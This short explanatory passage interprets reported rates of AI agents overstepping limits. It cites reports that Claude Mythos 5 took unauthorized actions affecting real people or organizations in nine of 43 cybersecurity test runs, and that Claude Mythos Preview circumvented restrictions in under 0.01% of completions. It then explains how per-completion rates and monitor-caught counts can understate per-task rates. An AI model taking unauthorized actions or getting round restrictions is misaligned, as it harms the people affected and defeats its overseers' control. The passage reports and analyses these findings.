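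Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. The UK AI Security Institute ran the challenge with internet access and with the model's usual safeguards switched off. That is about one run in five, but the model had been instructed to break into a simulated network, so the rate can't be applied to an agent that is looking for last month's report.

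According to the notes on its system card in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, monitoring found a much lower rate for Claude Mythos Preview, which circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent can produce a hundred or more during a task. If each violation occurred in a different task of a hundred completions, 0.01% of completions would be 1% of tasks. The figure also includes only violations the monitor caught, and most completions probably involved no restriction, so the rate among agents that met one could be far higher.
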